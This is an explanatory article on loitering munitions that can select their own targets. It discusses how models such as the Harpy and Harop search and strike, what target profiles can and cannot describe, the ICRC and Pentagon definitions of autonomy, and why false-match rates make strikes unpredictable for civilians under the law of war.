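# Loitering munitions that choose their own targets: what the user does not know, and who answers for the strike

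## What a loitering munition is and what its user decides at launch

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can wait over an area, for fifteen minutes or nine hours depending on the model, before it dives into a target and explodes. Journalists often call it a suicide drone or kamikaze drone. Armies use loitering munitions against radars, air-defence batteries and armoured vehicles, and increasingly against people. Manufacturers say that with most models on the market, a person watching a video feed approves the target before the munition strikes. Some models can strike without this approval. In that case the user, meaning whoever decides to launch the munition and sets its instructions, chooses a type of target and an area. The munition searches the area and strikes whatever matches a stored description.

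The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, addresses the legal difficulty this raises in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Users of such weapons, the ICRC writes, "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will set off a strike. Nor will they know exactly when and where the strike will come, or who and what else it will harm. Every weapon leaves something to chance, but a gunner who misses had a particular target in mind, while the user of one of these munitions has only a description. The ICRC also objects to saying that the weapon makes a "decision", because a person always decides to launch it and must judge whether the attack is lawful.

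### Between the missile and the drone

A guided missile also finds its own way to a target, but it has very little time to look for one. The American HARM missile and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, are both built to destroy the radars that direct anti-aircraft missiles. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and explosion and a range of about 55 miles, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, more than thirty times as long, and has a range of more than 300 miles. The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises nine hours, according to Bode and Watts' *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), a study of 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired.

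That extra time changes what a person needs to know before firing. A missile crew must have a fair idea of where the radar is, because the missile will come down within minutes. The first loitering munitions were for "targets that you know are there, but not exactly where", in a trade-press phrase that Bode and Watts quote. The operator is the person who watches or steers the munition after launch, and may also be the user. Many models let the operator call off the strike, which is known as an abort or wave-off, and some can land intact and fly again.

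A reusable armed drone, such as the large American MQ-9 Reaper, fires missiles and returns to base, whereas a loitering munition is itself the projectile. A loitering munition is also usually far cheaper. Bode and Watts put some versions of the Reaper at about $32 million and the Hellfire missile it fires at about $140,000. For the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition light enough for a backpack, they cite an estimate of $6,000 but think $50,000 more likely. Some models cost more because good sensors and protection against jamming are expensive. Still, at the lower end of the price range, an infantry platoon can have its own weapons for air strikes, and an army can afford to launch many munitions at once.

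Brookings suggests a third comparison, with a mine. Someone places an explosive in an environment, and it goes off when its sensors register certain characteristics. This describes the trigger well, and the ICRC likewise treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The comparison works less well for time and space. A landmine can stay deadly for decades after a war, whereas a loitering munition's flight ends within hours. But the munition also travels over an area where it might find a match, while a mine stays where it was placed.

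### From radar sites to the infantry platoon

Loitering munitions were a response to the radar-guided surface-to-air missiles of the Cold War, which were much cheaper than fighter jets and very good at shooting them down. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to these missiles in Vietnam. In "Wild Weasel" missions, a lead aircraft exposed a missile battery so that its companions could attack it, which put the crews at great risk. A loitering munition could both search for a battery and strike it with nobody on board.

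IAI developed the Harpy for this purpose during the 1980s and 1990s and sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Its seeker detects radar emissions, and it can dive on a matching emitter without an operator's supervision. In the late 1990s the company began work on a successor, the Harop, and first showed it publicly in 2009. The Harop has a camera and a two-way radio link, so an operator can inspect a target on video and decide whether to attack it. By then IAI had also developed a radio link for the Harpy that let people designate targets from a distance.

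One of the earliest loitering munitions chose its own individual targets, and cameras and radio links later made it possible for a person to choose them instead. This is the reverse of the usual story, in which people steadily hand over more to machines. The recent worry is that designers are now adding target-recognition software to weapons that already carry cameras.

Smaller computers and sensors then produced loitering munitions that soldiers could carry. The Switchblade 300, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Polish Warmate compete with mortars, artillery and grenades rather than bombers. Their targets also differ. Of the 24 models that Bode and Watts catalogued, 14 have people among their intended targets, and makers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. A radar of a known military type very likely belongs to an army, but no comparable signal identifies a soldier in a street, and a soldier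 who has surrendered may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting.

### Who picks the target

Public debate about loitering munitions often treats different arrangements as the same. They differ in who picks the specific target, meaning the actual object or person struck rather than the type it belongs to.

A person can pick the target and steer the munition into it, though a computer may do the actual flying. In 2020 a marketing executive at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, explained that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. The operator still chooses what to hit.

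With lock-on, a person picks the target and the munition follows it. The software may be sophisticated, but it only has to work out where the chosen object has gone. Some hobby drones similarly follow and film a skier after she taps her own image on a screen. The Harop works like this once its operator has selected something on the video feed. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a larger relative of the 300, could keep pursuing a selected target even after the radio link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

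In delegated targeting, the user chooses only a type of target and an area, and the munition selects the specific target. Similarly, someone who sets a mousetrap on the kitchen floor doesn't control which mouse it catches, when, or whether the animal that triggers it is a mouse. The standard military example is the Harpy. Its user decides to destroy enemy radars within a given area and period, and which radar it hits depends on which ones are transmitting while it is overhead. Just Security also mentions the V2U, a newer Russian munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and strike targets without an operator.

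Under delegated targeting, the user chooses a few settings and decides whether to launch. The user sets the search area, the zone in which the munition may look for a match, and can limit how long it looks. The munition also stores a target profile, a description such as a radar signal or a vehicle shape that sensor readings must match before it strikes. Bode and Watts point out that a profile can only approximate what the user has in mind, because it must consist of things a sensor can measure. If the user means to attack an enemy air-defence radar, for example, the profile might be a band of frequencies. A false match occurs when an object in the search area fits the profile but is not something the user meant to attack. The munition has no other record of the user's intention to check the match against.

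The same model of loitering munition can be under close human direction one day and select its own target the next, if its software allows both, so a maker's brochure rarely settles which arrangement applied to a particular launch. Makers generally advertise an arrangement in which software points out a possible target and an operator approves or refuses it. A person still picks the target, though from what the software has offered, and may approve it hastily under fire. Bode and Watts add that some of these weapons appear to have a latent ability to strike without approval. With the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, much depends on the army using it. It can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises, but Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target.

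### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Much of the literature discusses delegated targeting under the wider heading of autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of that term. Two definitions are especially influential.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced this wording from January 2023. In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, sensor readings trigger the strike based on a generalised target profile.

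The Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions agree on the plain cases. A Harpy searching alone is autonomous under both, or at least arguably so. A munition that an operator steers or locks onto a target is not, and the ICRC explicitly excludes lock-on. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's includes some very simple devices. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that a person can override is still autonomous if it will strike without that person doing anything. The 2023 revision of that definition kept the 2012 wording except for dropping "human" before "operator", according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

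Cases where a person has selected a group are harder. The Pentagon's directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a brigade launches a swarm of munitions at such a formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves open whether the munitions are still attacking the selected group if they now search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to it. Under the ICRC's approach, which looks at what triggers the strike, this seems to be delegated targeting once the munitions are matching individual tanks to a profile, whatever the launch order called it.

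American policy does not forbid such weapons outright, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement for a human "in the loop" that does not exist. The directive's wording may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

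### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines whether a weapon may be used. Calling the weapon autonomous does not settle the question. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and many of them also bind states as customary law. Three ideas in this body of law matter most for loitering munitions.

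Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or are defenceless because of wounds. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar nearly always qualifies. The ICRC explains that a civilian truck an army has borrowed to take soldiers to the front qualifies only while the army is using it that way. The same truck may be carrying a fleeing family the next morning.

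Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This judgment depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so the actual outcome does not by itself show whether the attack was lawful. The target's location can be decisive, since destroying a radar in empty desert may be plainly lawful when destroying an identical one beside an apartment block would not be.

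Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is one they may attack, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. If it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. "Feasible" means practicable in the conditions at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations.

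These duties fall on people, and all of them are easier to meet when someone knows what the weapon is about to hit. A user who lets the weapon choose its target does not know this, so in the ICRC's view the user must judge, before activating the weapon, whether it would be lawful to strike anything it could hit, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active.

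## How the munition searches for and selects a target

The user has to know how a munition searches to judge what it might hit. The Harpy's search is the easiest to understand because it looks only for radar transmissions and checks them against a simple rule.

### One flight of a Harpy

A user who wants to destroy enemy air defences may not know where they are. IAI's product page advertises that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". Before launch, the user instead supplies a search area and a description of the target. Bode and Watts explain that a preset route or GPS coordinates take the munition to the area where it will circle, and preset frequency bands define the radar signals it will look for. According to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), users of a newer version, the Harpy NG, also decide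 before launch whether it will attack a secondary target or crash in a chosen area if it fails to find its intended target.

The munition then launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies itself to the search area. Up to this point, its software only follows the user's route.

Once in the search area, the munition circles and picks up radar transmissions, and its software compares their frequencies with the stored bands. Transmissions outside those bands have no effect, and a silent radar produces no signal to compare. The enemy therefore has some influence over the selection, since a crew can remove its radar from the possible targets by keeping it off while the munition is overhead.

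According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the munition will attack any hostile radar that comes on nearby. But its receiver measures radio signals and cannot detect whether a radar is hostile. The user has concluded, from knowing who operates which radars in the area, that a matching radar will belong to the enemy. If both armies have bought the same model of radar, the user cannot tell them apart by frequency band and has to rely on the choice of area.

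When a signal matches, the munition homes in on its source. At this step, software selects a particular object as the target, and nobody has to confirm the selection.

If the radar signal stops, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling. IAI advertises this as an abort function, but it happens without an operator reconsidering the attack. The Harpy has no camera, so if a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the radar, the signal stays the same and the attack continues. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which analysts describe as a near copy of the Harpy, reportedly works in much the same way. Officials at its developer say that after losing a signal it can fly on for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on.

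The Harpy can do all this, but there is no public confirmation that any armed force has used it in autonomous mode. Bode and Watts could not verify when its users let it search alone and when they designated targets over the radio link that IAI added later. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), but doesn't name a battle or a mode. The ICRC (2021) listed loitering weapons "with autonomous modes" among weapons already in use against radars and possibly vehicles. That is good evidence that armies use weapons with such a mode, but weaker evidence that they switch it on.

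### Where the Harop's operator can step in

A Harop's flight begins similarly, but the Harop carries a camera instead of the radar seeker, as an IAI source explains in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*. Bode and Watts identify four points at which the Harop's operator can affect what happens.

The operator sets the area where the munition will wait, much as the Harpy's user does. While the munition is flying there or circling, the operator can redirect it over the radio link, perhaps because of a new report that the target is somewhere else. Before an attack, the operator looks at the target on video and judges whether to use force. After ordering the attack, the operator can still call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into view. The same munition can then try again.

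Video inspection makes the largest difference because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. A Harpy that finds a match will strike unless something stops it, whereas a Harop, as IAI advertises it, will keep circling until somebody picks a target. The operator can also see things that a search by radio frequency cannot detect, such as a bus beside the radar. The later discussion of supervision covers how much the operator can really make out on the screen and how long she has to look.

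Watts and Bode found analysts who describe the Harop as homing in on radar signals with no human intervention. But IAI says it took the radar seeker out, and the catalogue lists only cameras as the Harop's sensors. The analysts may have been thinking of the Harpy, which looks similar and uses similar launchers.

### What a target profile can describe

A radar frequency is one kind of target profile. Richard Moyes examined target profiles in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons. He points out that an artillery crew sets the place and time of a strike, whereas a person using a target profile specifies only a kind of object. The place and time then depend on where and when a sensor detects such an object.

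Landmines are the simplest case. In the paper's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150. The designer of the anti-personnel mine intended it for enemy soldiers, but it responds only to pressure, so a farmer or a cow will set it off too. Moyes adds that the gap between profile and intention matters more the longer a weapon is active and the more objects it meets, and a loitering munition that crosses a wide area for hours will meet many.

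A radar emission makes a fairly narrow profile, because most objects on a battlefield do not transmit radar signals, and only some of those that do use the same bands as air-defence radars. The signal is also closely tied to the reason for attacking, since a radar that is transmitting is probably in military use at that moment. However, airports and ships use radars too, and whether one of them would match depends on the bands the user has set. A narrow profile also means that the munition will pass over a real target whose signal is absent or not quite as expected. The user can loosen the profile to catch more of these targets, but it will then match more of the wrong objects, and the user will need stricter control over where the munition searches.

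Vehicles are a harder case because civilian engines are hot too. Moyes gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy enemy armour and launches a weapon that detects vehicles by their engine heat. The weapon could hit any civilian vehicle in the area, and since it may strike only once, each of them also lowers the chance that it will hit a military one. The commander therefore has both a humanitarian and a military reason to know what else fits the target profile. Moyes thinks that not having realised civilian cars would match it would be no excuse.

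Shape can narrow the profile, because a tank does not look much like a bus. But a tank looks different from above, from the side and under camouflage netting, and a profile loose enough to match it in all these conditions may also match other large objects. Military lorries, vans and pickups are even harder to identify, because armies and civilians drive the same models and military use may not be visible from the outside. The ICRC argues that attacks on such objects depend on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that a general profile handles badly.

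This problem is worst for profiles of people. In a second paper from 2019, by Maya Brehm, Article 36 points out that whether a person is a lawful target depends on membership in an armed force or a continuous fighting role in an armed group, not on appearance. A civilian can also become a lawful target by taking a direct part in the fighting, but only for as long as she does so. Her face, clothes and height may stay the same when she becomes a target, as may those of a soldier who surrenders.

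Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify the person holding it as a target, even combined with clothing, gestures and location. A police officer or a shepherd may carry a rifle. A better camera would show the rifle more clearly, but not whose side the person is on or what he is about to do. Determining those things requires judging the situation, and Brehm doubts that anyone can adequately encode such judgments.

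People also get these judgments wrong. Brehm discusses "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know because their characteristics seemed to fit terrorist activity. People intervened before every attack, but critics still objected that the categories did not match the legal ones and put civilian men of military age at particular risk. The ICRC rejects comparing people's judgments with a machine's to argue that the machine would do no worse. It says the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, and that any difficulty in foreseeing the effects of an attack is worse in the second case. The signature strikes support the ICRC on at least one point, because they show how unreliable a profile of a person can be even when someone is there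 to question it.

Some participants in the international debate have suggested adding profiles of things the weapon must not attack. For example, a munition might strike a certain heat shape unless it also detected a red cross. This could prevent some mistakes, but Moyes has several objections. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas the software would spare only what someone had listed. An ambulance with a muddy roof might not match its profile. And if armies learned that the emblem stopped certain weapons, some would be tempted to paint it on other things, which would endanger real ambulances.

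### Written rules and learned recognition

A person wrote the rules that the mine and the Harpy follow. Anything above a certain weight sets off the mine, and any signal within certain bands attracts the Harpy. Someone who knows the rule can work out in advance which unintended targets would also satisfy it, such as a cow for the mine or an airport radar for the Harpy.

Writing such a rule for a camera is much harder. A tank in a video image is a pattern of light and dark that changes with distance, angle and weather, and nobody can list every pattern a tank can produce. Developers can use machine learning instead. They give software many images, labelling those that contain a tank, and the software adjusts its internal settings until it sorts the examples well. It can then sort new images. The developers do not specify features such as a turret or tracks, and the software may be relying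 on something else, such as the kind of ground on which tanks appeared in the examples.

Learned recognition can distinguish objects that a crude rule would treat alike. A user might reasonably expect a program well trained to recognize tanks to make fewer mistakes than a weapon that attacks every hot engine. But the program's mistakes are harder to anticipate. According to Moyes, people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and an object that triggers it wrongly may look nothing like the target to a person. Users can be told to keep a heat-seeking weapon away from traffic, but it is less clear how to warn them about a program that might mistake an object nobody has thought of for a tank.

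Testing helps if it covers more than the intended targets. Moyes warns against testing a profile only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles. Even when a munition tests well, its risk of hitting the wrong target depends on what is in the search area. Suppose a program recognises every tank and wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a hundred. In an area with five tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it would accept the five tanks and about ten civilian vehicles. If the munition struck the first match it found, and was equally likely to find any of them first, it would hit a civilian vehicle two times out of three. In an area with the same tanks and no civilian traffic, it would make no such mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to written rules, but the user has a better chance of knowing which civilian vehicles a written rule would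 accept.

Some software could also keep learning after launch. If this changes the target profile in flight, neither the tests nor the user's judgment of lawfulness will have covered the profile the munition uses when it strikes. The ICRC regards opaque systems, especially those that change after activation, as potentially indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful under existing rules.

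The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) summarised a study that found machine learning in weapon systems "still experimental" because of its unpredictability. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported that weapons could identify more types of target, and linked advances in automatic target recognition to neural networks, a form of machine learning, and to more data. But in 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the loitering munitions they studied, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

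### The 2023 catalogue as a baseline

That finding comes from the most detailed public survey of automation in loitering munitions as of early 2023. Watts and Bode compiled entries on 24 models from makers' brochures, government press releases, news reports, other catalogues and social media. They relied first on makers and defence ministries where possible, and native speakers helped with Chinese and Russian sources. They wrote "No Data Available" where they found nothing.

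All 24 models appeared to have at least some automated navigation, which generally means they can fly to an area and circle there without a pilot. At least eight, including the Kargu-2 and both Switchblades, seemed to have software for recognising targets or other objects. For most models, makers advertised that a human approves the target, and most also had an abort function.

The count of eight is uncertain. It includes the Devil Killer, a South Korean munition whose entry relies on press coverage such as a 2012 newspaper report that it could "automatically find what it will strike". The project seems to have ended without any orders. The catalogue may also have missed models whose makers said little about their software. Watts and Bode call their entries indicative rather than definite, and stress that they had neither watched tests nor used the weapons. They also did not know what orders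 soldiers follow when operating them, so an entry can show that a feature may exist but not that anyone has used it.

The word "autonomous" can also mislead. Elbit, an Israeli company, described its SkyStriker as a "fully autonomous" munition that can strike "operator-designated targets", but striking a target the operator has designated is only lock-on. Makers also change their descriptions. In 2018 STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that the weapon might have attacked people in Libya without supervision, STM wrote that an operator carries out the whole strike and that autonomy is for navigation only. The public evidence does not show whether STM altered the weapon or just the advertisement.

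### What makers claimed in 2025 and 2026

IAI is more open about autonomy in its October 2025 brochure, where it calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that users can fire and forget. Palladyne AI likewise says on its sales page, *Harpy Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, that the weapon can "autonomously detect and strike" targets that are transmitting. These descriptions fit the sequence that Bode and Watts set out, and they suggest that the ability to strike without approval is still a selling point in this part of the market.

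IAI describes the Harop differently in *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from the same month, which advertises "man-in-the-loop attack" and an abort function. According to the brochure, though, the munition itself also finds and identifies targets and plans its approach, under human supervision. In an earlier description that Bode and Watts quote, the operator "uses the video image to select a target". The new wording may only be a copywriter's preference, but it would also fit a weapon whose software proposes targets and whose operator mostly approves them, which would give the operator a smaller part in the choice.

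The Mini Harpy stands out in the family because it has both a radar receiver and a camera. Watts and Bode explain that when the receiver detects a radar, the camera can turn to it so that an operator can look before approving an attack. They also cite a trade-press account that the munition could attack on its own when following a radar signal but needed an operator's guidance against targets that were not transmitting. That would limit the machine's own target selection to radar signals, the narrower kind of target profile.

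IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a September brochure, offers "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", and also a "man in the loop" to avoid unintended damage. IAI's product page describes the choice as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). If "all types" includes vehicles that emit nothing, the munition would have to recognise them by camera, which a vehicle's appearance makes difficult. But the brochure's wording might also cover a search by software that ends with a person's approval. IAI presumably gives buyers a clearer answer than it gives the public.

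Other companies now sell the software separately from the munition. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, published in June 2026, Ryan Tseng, the president of the American company Shield AI, said that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. This hit rate does not show who picked the targets, and a strike on the wrong lorry could count as a success.

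Armed forces use autonomous weapons with more restraint than the brochures suggest, according to an ICRC account updated in March 2026. The weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Many also stay in one place. A Harpy searching alone would attack a typical target but would not stay in one place, and the ICRC warns that the limits on where armies use such weapons, and against what, are loosening. The ICRC observed in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets, and that "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" would let them strike without approval.

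## What remains unknown after launch: which target, when and where

The user of a munition that can strike without approval does not know which object it will hit, when, or where in the search area. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) worry that autonomy puts "more distance in time, space and understanding" between a person's decision to use force and its consequences.

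### Which, when and where

A user can be fairly sure of a strike's target, time or place without knowing all three. If she sends a munition to search a single airfield for parked aircraft, she knows roughly where the strike will happen, but not which aircraft it will hit or when. If she lets it search a whole valley for ten minutes, she knows almost exactly when any strike will come, but not where. If the enemy has only one radar of a certain type, and nothing else transmits on its frequencies, she knows which radar the munition will hit, but not where, because the crew may drive the radar anywhere in the search area before switching it on.

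Which object the munition hits depends on how many things in its path could match the target profile. A larger area contains more of them, and a longer search gives more of them time to arrive. Civilian activity matters a great deal because every passing car or lorry is another chance of a false match. But some uncertainty remains even if every match is correct. A munition that recognises tanks perfectly may have three of them within reach, two in a forest and one outside a clinic, and the user doesn't know which it will find first.

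The strike can come at any moment while the munition is searching and free to attack. Moyes points out in his Article 36 paper that this period may be shorter than the flight. A munition that takes an hour to reach its search area and then searches for twenty minutes can strike only during those twenty minutes. But the user's information may be an hour old when the search begins, and a road that was empty at six in the morning may be full of commuters at seven.

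Doubling the length and width of the area where the weapon could strike gives four times as much ground, and the user has to know what is on all of it, because the warhead also harms whatever is near the target. Moyes notes that with a bigger warhead, the user needs to understand more of the target's surroundings, without knowing where the target will be.

Civilian activity also affects when and where the munition strikes. If many civilian vehicles match the profile, it will probably strike sooner and on a busy road. Bode and Watts are especially concerned about cities, where conditions change constantly and sensors detect only part of what is there. A munition over a city is therefore more likely to encounter something it was never tested on.

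### Why an accurate munition can still be unpredictable

Even very good software would not remove all these unknowns. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Holland Michel (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), helps to explain why by distinguishing technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability, as Bode and Watts summarise it, is a system's ability to carry out its task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions.

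Similarly, an insurer may forecast quite accurately how many drivers in a city will crash next year without knowing which ones. Suppose a munition recognises 90% of military vehicles in tests and wrongly accepts 1% of civilian ones as targets, and has exactly the same rates in war. Its technical predictability is then very high, but its user cannot tell which vehicle it will strike, because that depends on which vehicles drive past.

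ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) makes a related distinction between knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. The Harpy's user knows the process very well, but the outcome depends on which radar crew switches on its set. The ICRC argues that all autonomous systems are to a degree unpredictable in this broad sense, because their environment triggers them. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable too.

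Engineers can reduce both false matches and the user's uncertainty about what the munition will find. Software that made no false matches would greatly shorten the list of things a munition might hit, but the user would still not know which of the remaining objects would come into view first or what would be beside it. To learn that, she needs information about the search area, or a smaller area and a shorter search.

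Even technical predictability is hard to establish before a war. Test ranges rarely reproduce all the smoke, wreckage and decoys of a battlefield, and Bode and Watts warn that weapons using machine learning may work reliably only where conditions closely match their training data. When UNIDIR released Holland Michel's later report on such data problems, he said the ways autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" applies more to learned recognition than to a simple written rule like the Harpy's.

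Holland Michel also lists three things that make a system less predictable: a more complex task, a more complex environment, and more systems interacting. STM, for example, has described testing the Kargu-2 in swarms of up to twenty. After the first few munitions strike, drivers turn round, crews hide their vehicles and smoke covers the road. The tenth munition then searches an area quite unlike the one the user studied before launch.

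### A worked example

This example is invented, like the earlier one about tanks among civilian traffic, but it adds the time spent searching. A munition is looking for military vehicles and strikes the first match it finds. Vehicles pass within view of its sensor at random, with an average of 100 civilian vehicles and one military vehicle an hour. The munition mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for military ones and recognises 90% of the military vehicles.

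The expected rate is therefore 1.0 false match (100 × 0.01) and 0.9 correct matches (1 × 0.9) an hour, or 1.9 matches in total. The average wait for a match is 60 ÷ 1.9, or about 32 minutes. Since 1.0 of every 1.9 matches is false, about 53% of strikes are wrong.

The time of a strike can also differ widely from the average. If arrivals are random, one strike in ten comes within about three minutes of the start of the search, and one in ten comes after more than 70 minutes.

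Now suppose that only 10 civilian vehicles pass each hour. With the same software, false matches fall to 0.1 an hour, total matches fall to 1.0, and only 10% of strikes are wrong. The average wait rises to an hour because fewer false matches end the search early. A user who launches the munition expecting the quiet road and gets the busy one will have underestimated the risk of a wrong strike by a factor of five, however carefully the maker tested the munition.

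Better recognition of military vehicles would hardly help on the busy road. Raising it from 90% to 100% would lower the share of wrong strikes only from 53% to 50%. Cutting false matches from 1% to 0.1% would lower that share to 10%, as would removing nine tenths of the civilian traffic. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-match rate, which matters more than how often the munition recognises a tank.

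Limiting the length of the search lowers the chance of a wrong strike, but only by lowering the chance that any match turns up in time. The chance of a wrong strike within *T* hours is the share of matches that are false, multiplied by the chance of any match in that time. On the busy road, this is (1.0 ÷ 1.9) × (1 − e^(−1.9*T*)), where e is about 2.718. The table gives the results for both roads, rounded to the nearest percent.

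| Civilian vehicles an hour | Longest search | Wrong strike | Correct strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 minutes | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| 100 | 2 hours | 51% | 46% | 2% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 4% | 35% | 61% |
| 10 | 2 hours | 9% | 78% | 14% |

On the busy road, a 30-minute limit lowers the chance of a wrong strike from 51% to 32%, but only because the munition often runs out of time before it strikes anything. When it does strike, the strike is still wrong 53% of the time. Lighter traffic makes a wrong strike less likely and a correct one more likely.

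The example assumes steady traffic, whereas real traffic has rush hours and convoys. It also assumes that enemy crews do not hide or put out decoys, that the munition always hits what it selects, and that nobody calls off the strike. It counts any strike on a military vehicle as correct, even if the vehicle is in the middle of a crowd.

Its most doubtful assumption is probably that the mistakes are random. A false-match rate of 1% could mean that any civilian vehicle has a one in a hundred chance of being mistaken for a military one. It could also mean that the software always makes this mistake with one model of lorry, which makes up 1% of the test traffic. In that case the munition would be harmless to civilian vehicles on a road without such lorries, but very dangerous outside a depot with fifty of them.

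Mistakes of this second kind also recur from one munition to the next, whereas a tired gunner's mistake doesn't spread to other gunners. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) points out that mass-produced weapons have virtually identical hardware and software, so an error can affect all of them.

Military engineers have long used arithmetic like this. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, examines how likely a mission would be to succeed with munitions that would search an area and attack by themselves. Its formula for an area with several real targets has the same form as the one above, with square kilometres searched in place of hours.

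In one of Jacques's cases, a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target. It has an 80% chance of recognising the target and, if it attacks the target, an 80% chance of destroying it. At a rate of one false attack per 100 square kilometres searched, his formula gives the munition about a 50% chance of success. At one per 10 square kilometres, the chance falls to about 13%. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found the false attack rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such munitions.

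Jacques stresses that the rate of false attacks depends on the terrain and what the munition is looking for, as well as on the software. He expects far fewer false attacks when it is searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van around a highway junction. He also warns against assuming that munitions make mistakes independently of one another. Two that fly the same path in the same direction will see the same odd-looking lorry from the same angle, so he recommends sending them by different routes.

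Defenders of autonomous weapons have cases like the desert one in mind. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, mentions presentations at United Nations meetings that gave examples of autonomous systems that armies could use lawfully and without indiscriminate danger to civilians. In a 2019 paper, the ICRC doubted that this is possible outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". That still leaves room for some lawful use, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often a user can be sure that a place is simple enough and will stay that way.

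### Gunners, missile crews and mine-layers

A common objection is that soldiers have never known exactly whom their weapons would hit. Gunners work from reports that may be wrong, and a family may walk past just as the shell lands. Armies also sometimes shell a road junction at night because enemy lorries probably use it, though they cannot see whether any are there. A gunner firing at that junction may well know less about her victims than the user of a well-tested loitering munition.

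But the gunner has chosen the junction and the time. Before firing, she can find out what stands beside the junction and who is likely to be there at that hour, and someone can send a drone to look. If the shell misses, it will usually land fairly near where she aimed. To be as careful, the user of a munition that selects its own target would have to ask the same questions about every road in the search area, for every minute of the search. The objection is correct that victims are often unknown in war, but a gunner who knows the place and time can still learn a lot about who they might be.

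The contrast is weaker for some modern artillery. Sensor-fused munitions scan the ground below them for vehicles and fire at what they detect, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. Their user also leaves the final choice of target to a sensor, but within a much smaller area.

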